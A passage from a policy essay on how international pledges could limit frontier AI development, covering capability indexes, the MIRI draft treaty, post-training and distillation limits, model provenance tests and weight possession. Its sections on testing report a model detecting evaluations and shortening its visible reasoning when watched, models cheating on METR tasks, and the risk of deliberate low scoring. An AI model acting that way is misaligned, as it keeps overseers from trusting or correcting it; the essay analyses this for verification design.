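where s is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take s = 0.1 as an invented example. A model level with the test scores 50%, a model 20 points above it scores 88%, one 40 points above scores 98%, and one 60 points above scores 99.8%. The step from 40 to 60 is as large as the step from 0 to 20, but it adds less than two percentage points. If the test has 43 questions, that is less than one question. An index can therefore place a strong model only while it includes tests that the model still often fails, and somebody has to keep writing them.

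The choice of tests and models also affects the answer. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend starting with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. This may be partly because Anthropic could include models it hadn't released. thezvi argues that somebody looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. METR cautions that Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. A treaty that limits such an index would restrain progress in mathematics and programming more reliably than progress in skills such as planning a deception.

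### Staying a fixed distance behind

The leading states might care mostly that a renouncing state doesn't catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American work. A pledge could require the renouncing state to stay a set time behind the leading states, such as twelve months.

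In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. METR learned at Anthropic of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. A renouncing state can't stay twelve months behind models it doesn't know about, so the clause would have to refer to released models. But if American companies then delayed each release by another six months, the renouncing state's limit would fall by six months of progress without any amendment to the treaty.

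Months are a poor unit for measuring the gap. If the leaders move twice as fast, a 12-month gap contains as much progress as a 24-month gap did before. If they stop for a year, their best model is then a year old, and the renouncing state is allowed to match it. A gap measured in index points would not close during a pause, but it would bring back the difficulties of the index.

Lifland and colleagues propose a more workable age limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. A company knows when its own models finished training, and an auditor with access to its records could check. However, the rule would restrict how companies use their newest models while still letting them develop new ones.

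### Superintelligence in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set the limit at an extreme ability. Article II of the MIRI draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity."

If a superintelligence is defined as a model that could destroy humanity, no inspector could test for one. Only the destruction of humanity would prove that a model had this ability, and a failed attempt would prove little, because the same model might succeed with more copies, better tools or more time. Inspectors could test parts of the ability, such as breaking into computers or carrying out long plans, but nobody knows which combination of scores would be enough. Whether a model qualifies also depends on the rest of the world. If governments greatly improved their defences, a model could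 stop being a superintelligence without any change to its weights.

The definition also leaves out many dangerous models, including one that could kill a million people and one that could replace every human AI researcher. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before a model can automate AI research, but they rely on the limits on compute and research to do so.

Lifland and colleagues face a similar difficulty with the rule they consider ideal, a maximum level of risk that independent assessors would enforce. Their example is less than 1% existential risk a month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A company that stayed at 1% every month would accumulate about 11% risk over a year. They acknowledge that assessing risk is subjective, which makes the rule vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Rival states would also argue over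 the assessors themselves.

### Presuming the aim

The MIRI draft uses a presumption to get around its untestable definition. AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the agreement's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence."

The aim matters because Article XII permits force only against activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The treaty presumes this aim when an unauthorised training run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so an accuser needs evidence only of the run. Under the NPT, an accuser needs evidence of what the developer intended. Enforcing the part of the draft that sounds like a capability limit therefore depends on the compute limit.

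The upgrade of the larger Apertus model would have exceeded the draft's limit on retraining existing models. If the draft had been in force and nobody had authorised the work, the law would have presumed that a Swiss university project was an attempt to build a superintelligence. Any use of force would still have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the dispute procedure would give the accused state five days to explain itself. But the draft has no rule about what evidence would rebut the presumption.

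It is also narrower than it first appears, because it refers only to the limits in Article IV, which deals with training. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips breaches Article V and forbidden work on algorithms breaches Article VIII, but an accuser would still have to show the aim in both cases. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP without asking for approval, lawyers could argue over whether it had violated a "limit" or only a duty to report.

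A non-development pledge could use a milder version:

> Inspectors will presume that unauthorised training above X FLOP is frontier development unless the state gives them the model and its training records and they conclude otherwise.

This puts the burden of proof on the state, which has the evidence. It also uses capability tests to show that a model is weak, which they can sometimes do, for example when a model exceeded X only because its training was wasteful.

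### Testing comes too late

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a laboratory acting in good faith could finish training, run the tests and discover that it had put its government in breach of a capability limit. By then the weights would exist, and inspectors couldn't be sure that the laboratory had deleted every copy.

A model's capability can change after training. Scher and colleagues mention that somebody might discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model much better at a critical test. A ministry's model could then comply with the limit in March and exceed it in June with identical weights. The clause would have to state which methods count and from what date. It would also need a remedy for a model that becomes illegal after thousands of people have started using it. Punishing the state for someone else's discovery would be hard to defend.

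### One model, several scores

If the parties test a model after training, its score can depend on the testing software. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, its test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard testing software and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it as it works. If a treaty had set the limit at 80%, Astra would have exceeded it only when tested with the second software.

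METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, METR first measured a time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, it was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The choice of success rate changed the result more than tenfold.

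Cheating made an even bigger difference. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A model that finds an unauthorised way to the answer has also demonstrated an ability, possibly one that worries the parties more than the ability being tested. That is a reason to take these attempts into account, even though an examiner would exclude them.

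Tests also become too easy as models improve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and fourteen months later Astra reached 97.6%. A limit of 50% would have seemed at the start to leave decades of room. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in between Epoch AI found errors in the original 50 problems and replaced them with a corrected set of 43. Treaty drafters would have had to choose between a fixed set of questions with known mistakes and a set that somebody could change later.

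A treaty annex could specify the questions, the software, the tools and time available to the model, the success rate and how to treat cheating. But a developer can train a model for tests the developer has seen, or avoid training it on the skills they measure. Lifland and colleagues would include private tests to make this harder. A state could then be accused of breaking the treaty because of a model's answers to questions the state wasn't allowed to read.

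Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, was already worried by early 2025 that capability evaluation wasn't mature enough for how governments expected to use it. It considered existing benchmarks inadequate for measuring the abilities that bear on catastrophic risk. The 2026 results do little to ease these concerns.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. When they told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

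Those findings concern how a model behaves, not what it can do. A model that behaves well under observation may still solve every problem it is given, and nothing in this account shows Astra deliberately scoring low. For a capability limit, though, deliberate low scoring is the concern, and a model has to recognise a test before it can treat it differently. Shorter reasoning records would also make it harder for an inspector to tell a model that can't solve a problem from one that isn't trying.

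A developer could also want low scores. Under a capability limit, a renouncing state would benefit from a model that did badly in the inspectors' tests but well in the state's own use. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer without help, the inspector knows it has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the inspector may have used the wrong prompt or allowed too little time, or the developer may have trained the model to fail.

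### What a verifier would need to see

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of the access required. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR received data on training and compute, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Even with the company's cooperation, it could only narrow its estimate of the acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times.

Much of the evidence then stayed private. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. A treaty's inspectors would face the same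 problem with a renouncing state. They could show every member a count of the state's chips, but sharing the best proof that its model was too capable might show other members how to build one.

A company's written account is no substitute for access. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic reported in February about the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published.

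To check a capability limit, inspectors would need working copies of the models, enough chips to run them properly, and permission to try different prompts and tools. A score submitted by the state could be accurate but misleading. If the treaty set the limit at 45% on the university-level picture questions, a state could truthfully report the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's score with thinking mode off, which is within the limit, even though the model exceeds the limit with thinking mode on.

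Above all, inspectors need a complete list of models, because they can't test a model that the state never declared. Chip records can help them check whether the list is complete. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If the state's declared training and inference add up to 9 × 10^24, then 3 × 10^24 is unexplained, enough for three training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. The chips may have been idle, but inspectors can ask the state to account for the difference. They couldn't do this calculation for a hidden site, so they would still need to look for hidden chips under a capability limit.

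### Using tests as triggers

Most of these objections apply to a test whose result alone determines whether a state has broken its promise. They are less serious when the test only prompts someone to act. A mistaken high score then delays a developer, and a mistaken low score leaves the compute limit in force.

Scher and colleagues use tests in this way. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, their technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs. "Worrisome" is too vague to define a breach, but it may be adequate for a temporary order. The veto is again the weak point, because the United States or China could block a pause in its own training, while a renouncing state could not.

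A pause order also has to arrive in time. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about three days for 10^24 FLOP, and METR's investigation took eleven weeks. Inspectors can't wait for a finished evaluation while the chips keep running. The pledge should make the run wait for them:

> The developer will stop training at each agreed amount of compute and continue only after inspectors have tested the model and given written consent.

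Short, rough tests would be enough at most of these stops, with a longer review if a score rose unexpectedly. This testing would catch some dangerous models before training finished, but it would miss any ability that appeared after the last stop.

In one option described by Lifland and colleagues, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure frontier capabilities and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow. Even a flawed index of capabilities could be useful for this if its flaws stayed roughly the same from one measurement to the next.

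The same method can correct a compute limit as algorithms improve. Suppose the best declared models trained with 10^24 FLOP reach a certain score one year, and models trained with 3 × 10^23 reach it the next. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 3.3, so the technical body can lower the limit to 3 × 10^23 to hold permitted capability roughly steady, without relying on a rate that negotiators guessed years earlier. Article XIII of the MIRI draft provides for tests for this purpose. These tests would not detect progress made in secret, and a test that had become too easy would have to be replaced before it could measure further gains.

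If a renouncing state trained few models itself, its limit would fall mainly because of results from other countries. It would have good reason to ask for those results before accepting a lower number. The MIRI draft allows the technical body to share a summary with member states, but does not require it to.

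## Prohibiting fine-tuning and distillation of frontier models

A state that never starts a large training run can still obtain a near-frontier model by fine-tuning or distilling someone else's model. Neither method requires the thousands of chips that inspectors would look for.

Fine-tuning requires either a model's weights or a service in which the developer retrains the model on a customer's examples and keeps the weights, but distillation requires only the model's outputs. A ban on one therefore still permits the other. A ministry can also combine the two by fine-tuning an open model on a closed model's answers. Researchers have produced some of the cheapest published gains this way.

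### What the MIRI draft allows

Scher and colleagues wrote their post-training limit mainly for models that already exist. They think nobody can feasibly stop people from using public weights, but governments can stop large modifications to them. Their draft agreement therefore prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and counts all training of a model created before the agreement as post-training.

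The usual compute formula, turned round, converts these limits into tokens:

D = C / (6 × N)

If Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active weights, the lower of the published figures, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train it on about 34 billion tokens, and 10^23 is enough for about 340 billion. A long novel is around 150,000 tokens, so even the smaller amount covers more than 200,000 novels. A hospital group with a million patient records of 1,000 tokens each would use about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP to train the model on all of them once, which is 3% of the amount that requires approval.

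The hospital might still have to rent chips at a monitored site, because the full model doesn't fit in the memory of an unmonitored cluster. Many users avoid this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. A clause against "altering the weights" of a frontier model would not cover this method. The MIRI draft covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters, which seems broad enough to include it.

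The rule about older models could lead developers to retrain weak models from scratch instead of upgrading them. The upgrade of the smaller Apertus model took 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the draft would prohibit it. But if inspectors approved, the Swiss team could train a new model from scratch with 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as the original and the upgrade together. The team would waste most of that compute repeating work it had already done. Drafters could avoid this by applying the lower limit only to older models that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, which are the ones the limit is for.

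The draft limits distillation less strictly than fine-tuning, apparently by accident. Articles II and IV don't mention distillation, and training a student model from scratch on a teacher's outputs counts as pre-training. The developer could therefore use up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit for fine-tuning the teacher. Above 10^22 FLOP, however, inspectors can examine all the training data, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could leave distillation off that list. Below 10^22 FLOP, the developer needs no approval and can ignore the list.

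### What small training runs can achieve

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Before training, the model solved 8 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the team made it think for longer.

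DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned an Alibaba model of the same size on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its own much larger model. The fine-tuned model solved 73% of the same competition problems on average, against 80% for R1. The small model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Assuming the examples averaged 8,000 tokens and the training went through them twice, the distillation took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, not counting the compute used to run R1.

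Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4 probably used far more compute. Mistral had 3,800 chips, each faster than an H100. Even a tenth of them, each running at 40% of an H100's full speed, would have performed 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three weeks.

| Training | Compute in FLOP | Measured result | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s1*, 1,000 examples | At most 2.5 × 10^19 | From 8 to 15 of 30 problems | Needs no approval |
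| DeepSeek, 800,000 examples | About 2.5 × 10^21, on the assumptions above | 73% of the same problems | Needs no approval |
| Mistral, three weeks of reinforcement learning | Probably above 10^23 | From 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Probably prohibited |

Inspectors could enforce a compute limit on reinforcement learning at Mistral's scale, but not realistically on training as small as that in *s1*. A single H100 can perform 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in seven hours, and no inspector could track what every such chip is doing in every seven-hour period. Lowering the post-training limit from 10^23 FLOP to 10^22 or even 10^21 wouldn't change this.

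These results call for some caution because thirty problems are very few and mathematics rewards long written reasoning more than most tasks do. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the Alibaba model must have learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and fine-tuning on Gemini's solutions mainly got it to use what it had learned. A state that is allowed to keep a strong base model therefore already has most of the ability that a fine-tuning ban is meant to withhold.

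Distillation also tends to produce a model somewhat less capable than the original, as it did at DeepSeek. If negotiators mainly want to prevent superintelligence, they may be able to tolerate a state that copies last year's model. But if they worry about cyber-attacks or biological weapons, the copy is nearly as dangerous as the original, and possibly more so. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that the company's own models have.

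### How New York defined distillation and then dropped it

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for AI developers, briefly contained a definition that a pledge could use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in December 2025. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, or one produced by distilling such a model at a computing cost above $5 million.

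The $5 million floor would have exempted nearly everything discussed here. At MIRI's rough price of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, fifty times the MIRI draft's post-training limit. The act also counted only the final training run toward the floor, which left out fees for the teacher's answers, though these could be the larger expense.

The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples of correct answers, so the definition arguably didn't cover reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. It didn't cover a student as large as its teacher. It also didn't cover a model distilled from another student, because the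 teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 test. And "similar or equivalent" would have required the parties to compare the two models' abilities, which raises the same difficulties as a capability limit.

Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the dollar threshold, mostly to align the law with California's. The amended text, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It counts a distilled model as a frontier model only if the model's own training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations.

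The current act also distinguishes the model from the person who trains it. A "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. A firm that briefly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model therefore seems to have no developer's duties, although Cooley advises firms that fine-tune to check whether the law covers them. This distinction is sensible in a law about paperwork for big companies, but a pledge that copied it would let a state fine-tune any frontier model it could get.

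### The European one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider, responsible for the result, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

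The rule is deliberately lenient. The European Commission says that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. For DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be around 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *s1* training used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the model it started from.

A proportional rule would work badly in a pledge, because it allows more retraining the larger the original model is. Somebody modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use 3.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold at which two of the treaty proposals prohibit training outright. The Commission chose a proportional rule because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, and it wants to treat modifiers of large and small models alike. A pledge should be stricter on modifiers of large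 models. A fixed limit achieves this, since 10^23 FLOP is enough to train an 8-billion-weight model on about 2 trillion tokens, but Mistral Large 4 on only 340 billion.

Two details of the guidelines would be worth copying. First, if a developer combines the weights of several models, the compute used to train them counts towards the new model's total. The MIRI draft defines training as optimisation by a search or learning method, and averaging two sets of weights arguably involves neither. Second, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who is modifying a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a developer's service. By that test, a foreign company that controlled the weights would be the modifier even if a ministry chose the training examples and paid for the work. A pledge should therefore forbid the state to train a prohibited model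 "or have one trained".

### Counting the text that a teacher writes

A treaty that counts only changes to weights ignores the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is model-written text used for training. Suppose a university fine-tunes Apertus 8B on 100 billion tokens generated by Mistral Large 4, after discarding nine tokens for every one it kept. Mistral Large 4 would have to generate 1 trillion tokens, and each token takes 2 FLOP per active weight.

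| What the treaty counts | Total FLOP | Under the MIRI draft's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^21 | Needs no approval |
| Training, and writing the text it used | 1.5 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Training, and writing all the text, including what it discarded | 1.03 × 10^23 | Prohibited |

The Commission has chosen the strictest of these methods for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. This applies only to synthetic data that isn't public, because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

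Leaving out the teacher's training compute is hard to avoid, because otherwise a small model trained on a few hundred answers from GPT-6 Astra would be assigned Astra's entire total. But leaving it out lets a student model come close to a frontier model's ability with a total thousands of times smaller. The exemption for public data leaves out still more compute. Once anyone publishes a teacher's answers, as *s1* did with its thousand examples, every later user can train on them without counting the compute used to generate them.

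Public AI-written text is an even bigger problem for an outright ban. Much of the recent text on the web comes from AI models, including the strongest ones. Taken literally, a promise never to train on a frontier model's outputs would forbid training on almost any recent collection of web pages. The clause would have to cover only outputs that someone deliberately collected for training, so the ban would again depend on purpose.

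### The accusations of 2026

Most public information about large-scale distillation comes from a dispute between American companies and their Chinese competitors. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese firms were getting round its access restrictions by using third-party routers, which pass on requests.

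Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It acknowledged that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method, and that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. It objected to competitors breaking its terms of service and the rules on where people may use Claude. In September the US National Security Agency issued an advisory, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories in China.

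China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics pointed out that people have also accused the American companies of training on books and articles without permission. Tom's Hardware also cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and from other models to produce early training data for its Inkling model. If true, this would mean that an American company has also distilled a Chinese model.

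The accusers have better evidence of copying than of its results. A provider can count accounts and messages, but its logs don't show what a customer later did with the answers or how much a model gained from them. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. The companies also have a commercial interest in the matter, and the account records are private. Large-scale collection probably took place, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

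Anthropic's numbers are still useful for testing a compute limit. If we assume for illustration that an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 49 billion active weights on all of them would take about 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP. So a campaign that Anthropic calls industrial-scale might have led to a training run too small to need approval under the MIRI draft.

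### Looking for a breach in the provider's records

A provider is the only outsider who can see distillation while it is happening. It can look for accounts that send unusually many questions, or that send similar questions in a coordinated way. But 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach. If a router resells access, the provider may see only the router. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations. Those conversations came from legitimate accounts, so the provider had nothing suspicious to notice at the time.

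Under a pledge, the provider would usually be a foreign company with an interest in the outcome. The treaty could let the company report suspected collection to inspectors, who would then ask the state for an explanation, but it should probably not treat the company's own count as proof of a breach. If the teacher model is open-weight, the state can run a copy on its own chips, so there is no provider to ask.

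### Testing where a model came from

Inspectors could instead examine the finished model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reviews an earlier method that compares a suspect model's performance on text from the original model's training data with its performance on similar text outside that data. A clear difference suggests that the suspect model was derived from the original. Other methods compare the two models' answers, but the paper warns that such comparisons aren't always reliable. It presents a statistical test that gives an exact p-value, the chance of seeing a match at least this strong if the models are unrelated.

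A developer can also prepare for theft by teaching its model a distinctive way of answering questions on a chosen subject, which works like a fingerprint. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested one such method on three models. The method detected the fingerprint in all 57 tests, some of them after fine-tuning. In an experiment with a small model of 3 billion weights, it also recognised a student model trained on the fingerprinted model's answers, even when only 5% of those answers came from the chosen subject.

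The test's weak point is that it included only three models without the fingerprint. The researchers flagged none of them, but a method that wrongly flagged 60% of such models would still have a 6% chance of the same result. The earlier work on provenance also found that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, so inspectors would want independent trials before trusting any particular mark.

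*Stemma* (2026) used a more demanding set of comparisons: 98 pairs of related models and 672 unrelated pairs, including models with similar designs and training recipes. It reports how many related pairs a method finds when the method wrongly matches 1% of unrelated ones. A treaty might need a lower error rate. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 models in a country, 10 of which derive from a prohibited one, and the test finds 9 of them. At a 1% error rate, it would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged models would be false matches.

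Error rates matter less if a match only leads to an inspection. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) likewise uses p-values to keep false accusations rare, but a p-value can't establish that a state broke its pledge. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that a model may have several ancestors, through repeated fine-tuning or the merging of weights. A model may also carry traces of a frontier model because its developer trained it on ordinary web text. Even when ancestry is proven, inspectors still don't know how much compute the developer used or whether the training took place before the pledge. A provenance test is therefore better evidence of a breach under a complete ban, which prohibits any derivation, than under a limit that allows some.

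Inspectors could answer more of these questions by examining training data. Where the MIRI draft lets them see it, they could compare the files with bills for access to foreign models. But an operator could leave a file out, and a hospital's training data would contain patient records. The draft's safeguards for such data are logging inspectors' access and preventing them from taking away storage devices or data. Extending these inspections to runs the size of *s1* would mean searching the computers of thousands of ordinary organisations.

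### Who would lose under a complete ban

A complete ban is the simplest to word, but it would affect many people who pose no danger. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing general-purpose models rather than develop their own. Much the same is probably true of hospitals that want a model to follow their own record-keeping, and of translators working in languages that the big developers neglect.

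A ban on distillation would also take away small, cheap models that run on a clinic's own computer. These matter most to poor states, which can least afford to run a frontier model. A ban on fine-tuning would hinder even safety work, because a ministry would have to fine-tune an open model to make it refuse dangerous requests.

### Narrower wordings

A pledge could exempt models by purpose, such as those for medicine, education or translation. This works better for distillation than for fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can competently do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, isn't a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A drafter could likewise exempt distilled models that can do only a narrow task, and an inspector could test them. But if a hospital fine-tuned Mistral Large 4 on medical terms, the model could still write code and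 analyse computer networks, so an inspector could infer little about its abilities from its stated purpose.

A pledge could also restrict post-training by scale, with a limit on the total compute used for all post-training since the pledge. This would prohibit large reinforcement-learning projects but would not affect ordinary users. Inspectors could use chip records to check for the biggest violations. The limit should include the compute used to generate training text, or the university in the example above could do most of its work without it being counted. The limit would still not cover *s1*, which used too little compute.

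The state could promise not to raise a model's score on agreed tests by more than a set number of points. Inspectors would test the original and modified versions with the same software, which would prevent some disputes about test conditions. A hospital's version would normally pass, but *s1*, which nearly doubled its mathematics score, might not. Each version must be compared with the original, because otherwise a developer could exceed the limit through a series of small improvements that each complied. This wording is less suitable for distillation because a student model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with, so the drafter would need to set a fixed maximum score for students.

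As with any capability limit, the developer would learn the result only after training. Adding a compute limit would at least give developers a number they could follow in advance:

> The state will not modify a frontier model, or have one modified, if all modifications since the pledge together use more than 10^22 FLOP, including the compute used to generate text for them, or raise any agreed score more than G points above the original model's.

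Here G should be larger than the normal variation between two tests of the same model. Distillation needs its own sentence:

> The state will not collect more than T tokens of a frontier model's outputs a year for training general-purpose models, or permit anyone to do so, without inspectors' consent.

A token limit is easier to apply than a FLOP limit when the teacher is closed, because customers don't know how much compute an answer took but usually pay by the token. Inspectors could compare the state's declaration with the provider's bills. An open-weight teacher would generate no bills, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and whatever training data the state let them see.

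## Limiting possession of frontier model weights

A state that holds a frontier model's weights can run the model on its own chips, for any purpose, without the developer knowing. Copying the file involves no training, so neither a compute limit nor a ban on fine-tuning and distillation prevents it. Drafters who want to close this gap could add a clause on possession:

> The state will not acquire, retain or use the weights of a frontier model, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.

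The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids states to acquire, retain or use the weapons it covers. These verbs overlap, but that does no harm because nobody has an innocent reason to keep such weapons. The choice of verb matters much more for model weights, which people hold for many innocent reasons, sometimes without having asked for them.

### How a state comes to hold weights

The easiest way to acquire frontier model weights is to download them. Since Mistral published Large 4, anyone in a renouncing state with an internet connection has been able to do so. If the pledge banned acquiring published weights, the state would be in breach whenever a student downloaded them. A ban on retaining them would achieve little, since someone who deletes the file can download it again. A government could hope to enforce only a ban on using them, and then only against large users such as ministries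 and data centres.

A developer can also license closed weights to a ministry or company and hand over a copy. The term "acquire" works well here, because the two parties sign a contract and the treaty can require inspectors' approval before the transfer. When the licence ends, the holder must stop retaining the weights, but nobody can check whether it has kept a copy.

"Acquire" is again the right verb when the state's own agents steal weights, because the government chose to act and other states can hold it responsible. The clause should cover attempted theft and theft by hackers whom the state pays or directs. It should also forbid retaining stolen weights, since otherwise a state could steal a model the week before signing and lawfully keep it.

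Sometimes a state receives a copy of model weights that somebody else stole. A criminal group might sell it, a friendly intelligence service might pass it on, or an employee might bring it home from a job abroad. If the treaty prohibited acquiring weights, the state would be in breach as soon as the file reached a government server, even if someone had sent it there to cause trouble. It is fairer to prohibit retaining them, with a few days allowed for reporting the copy. If drafters added "knowingly", a state could claim that it did not know where the file came from.

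Developers could weaken that excuse by giving inspectors a hash of each model file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Inspectors could then recognise an exact copy without seeing the original. A matching hash is very strong evidence of what a file is, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a mismatch is little evidence that the file is a different model.

The clause must also define what counts as a copy. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is a working version of the same model, even though rounding has slightly changed most of its weights. The treaty should therefore cover a frontier model's weights "and any weights derived from them".

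### Whether to exempt published weights

Scher and colleagues think nobody can feasibly stop people from using public weights, which is a strong reason to exempt such weights. A ban would also leave the state's cyber-defenders without a model that any attacker can download. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in a 2024 report, credited open-weight models with bringing more people into AI research, including those with few resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends keeping open models as a fallback in case a state loses access to closed ones.

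But exempting published models would weaken the limit considerably. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, a state allowed to hold any published model would typically give up only about four months of progress. If the pledge also required any model the state built to be at least twelve months behind the frontier, the state could download models about eight months ahead of any it was allowed to build.

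The four-month figure is also an average, and the lag may be shorter for the ability that worries negotiators, as it seems to be for Mistral Large 4 in cyber-security.

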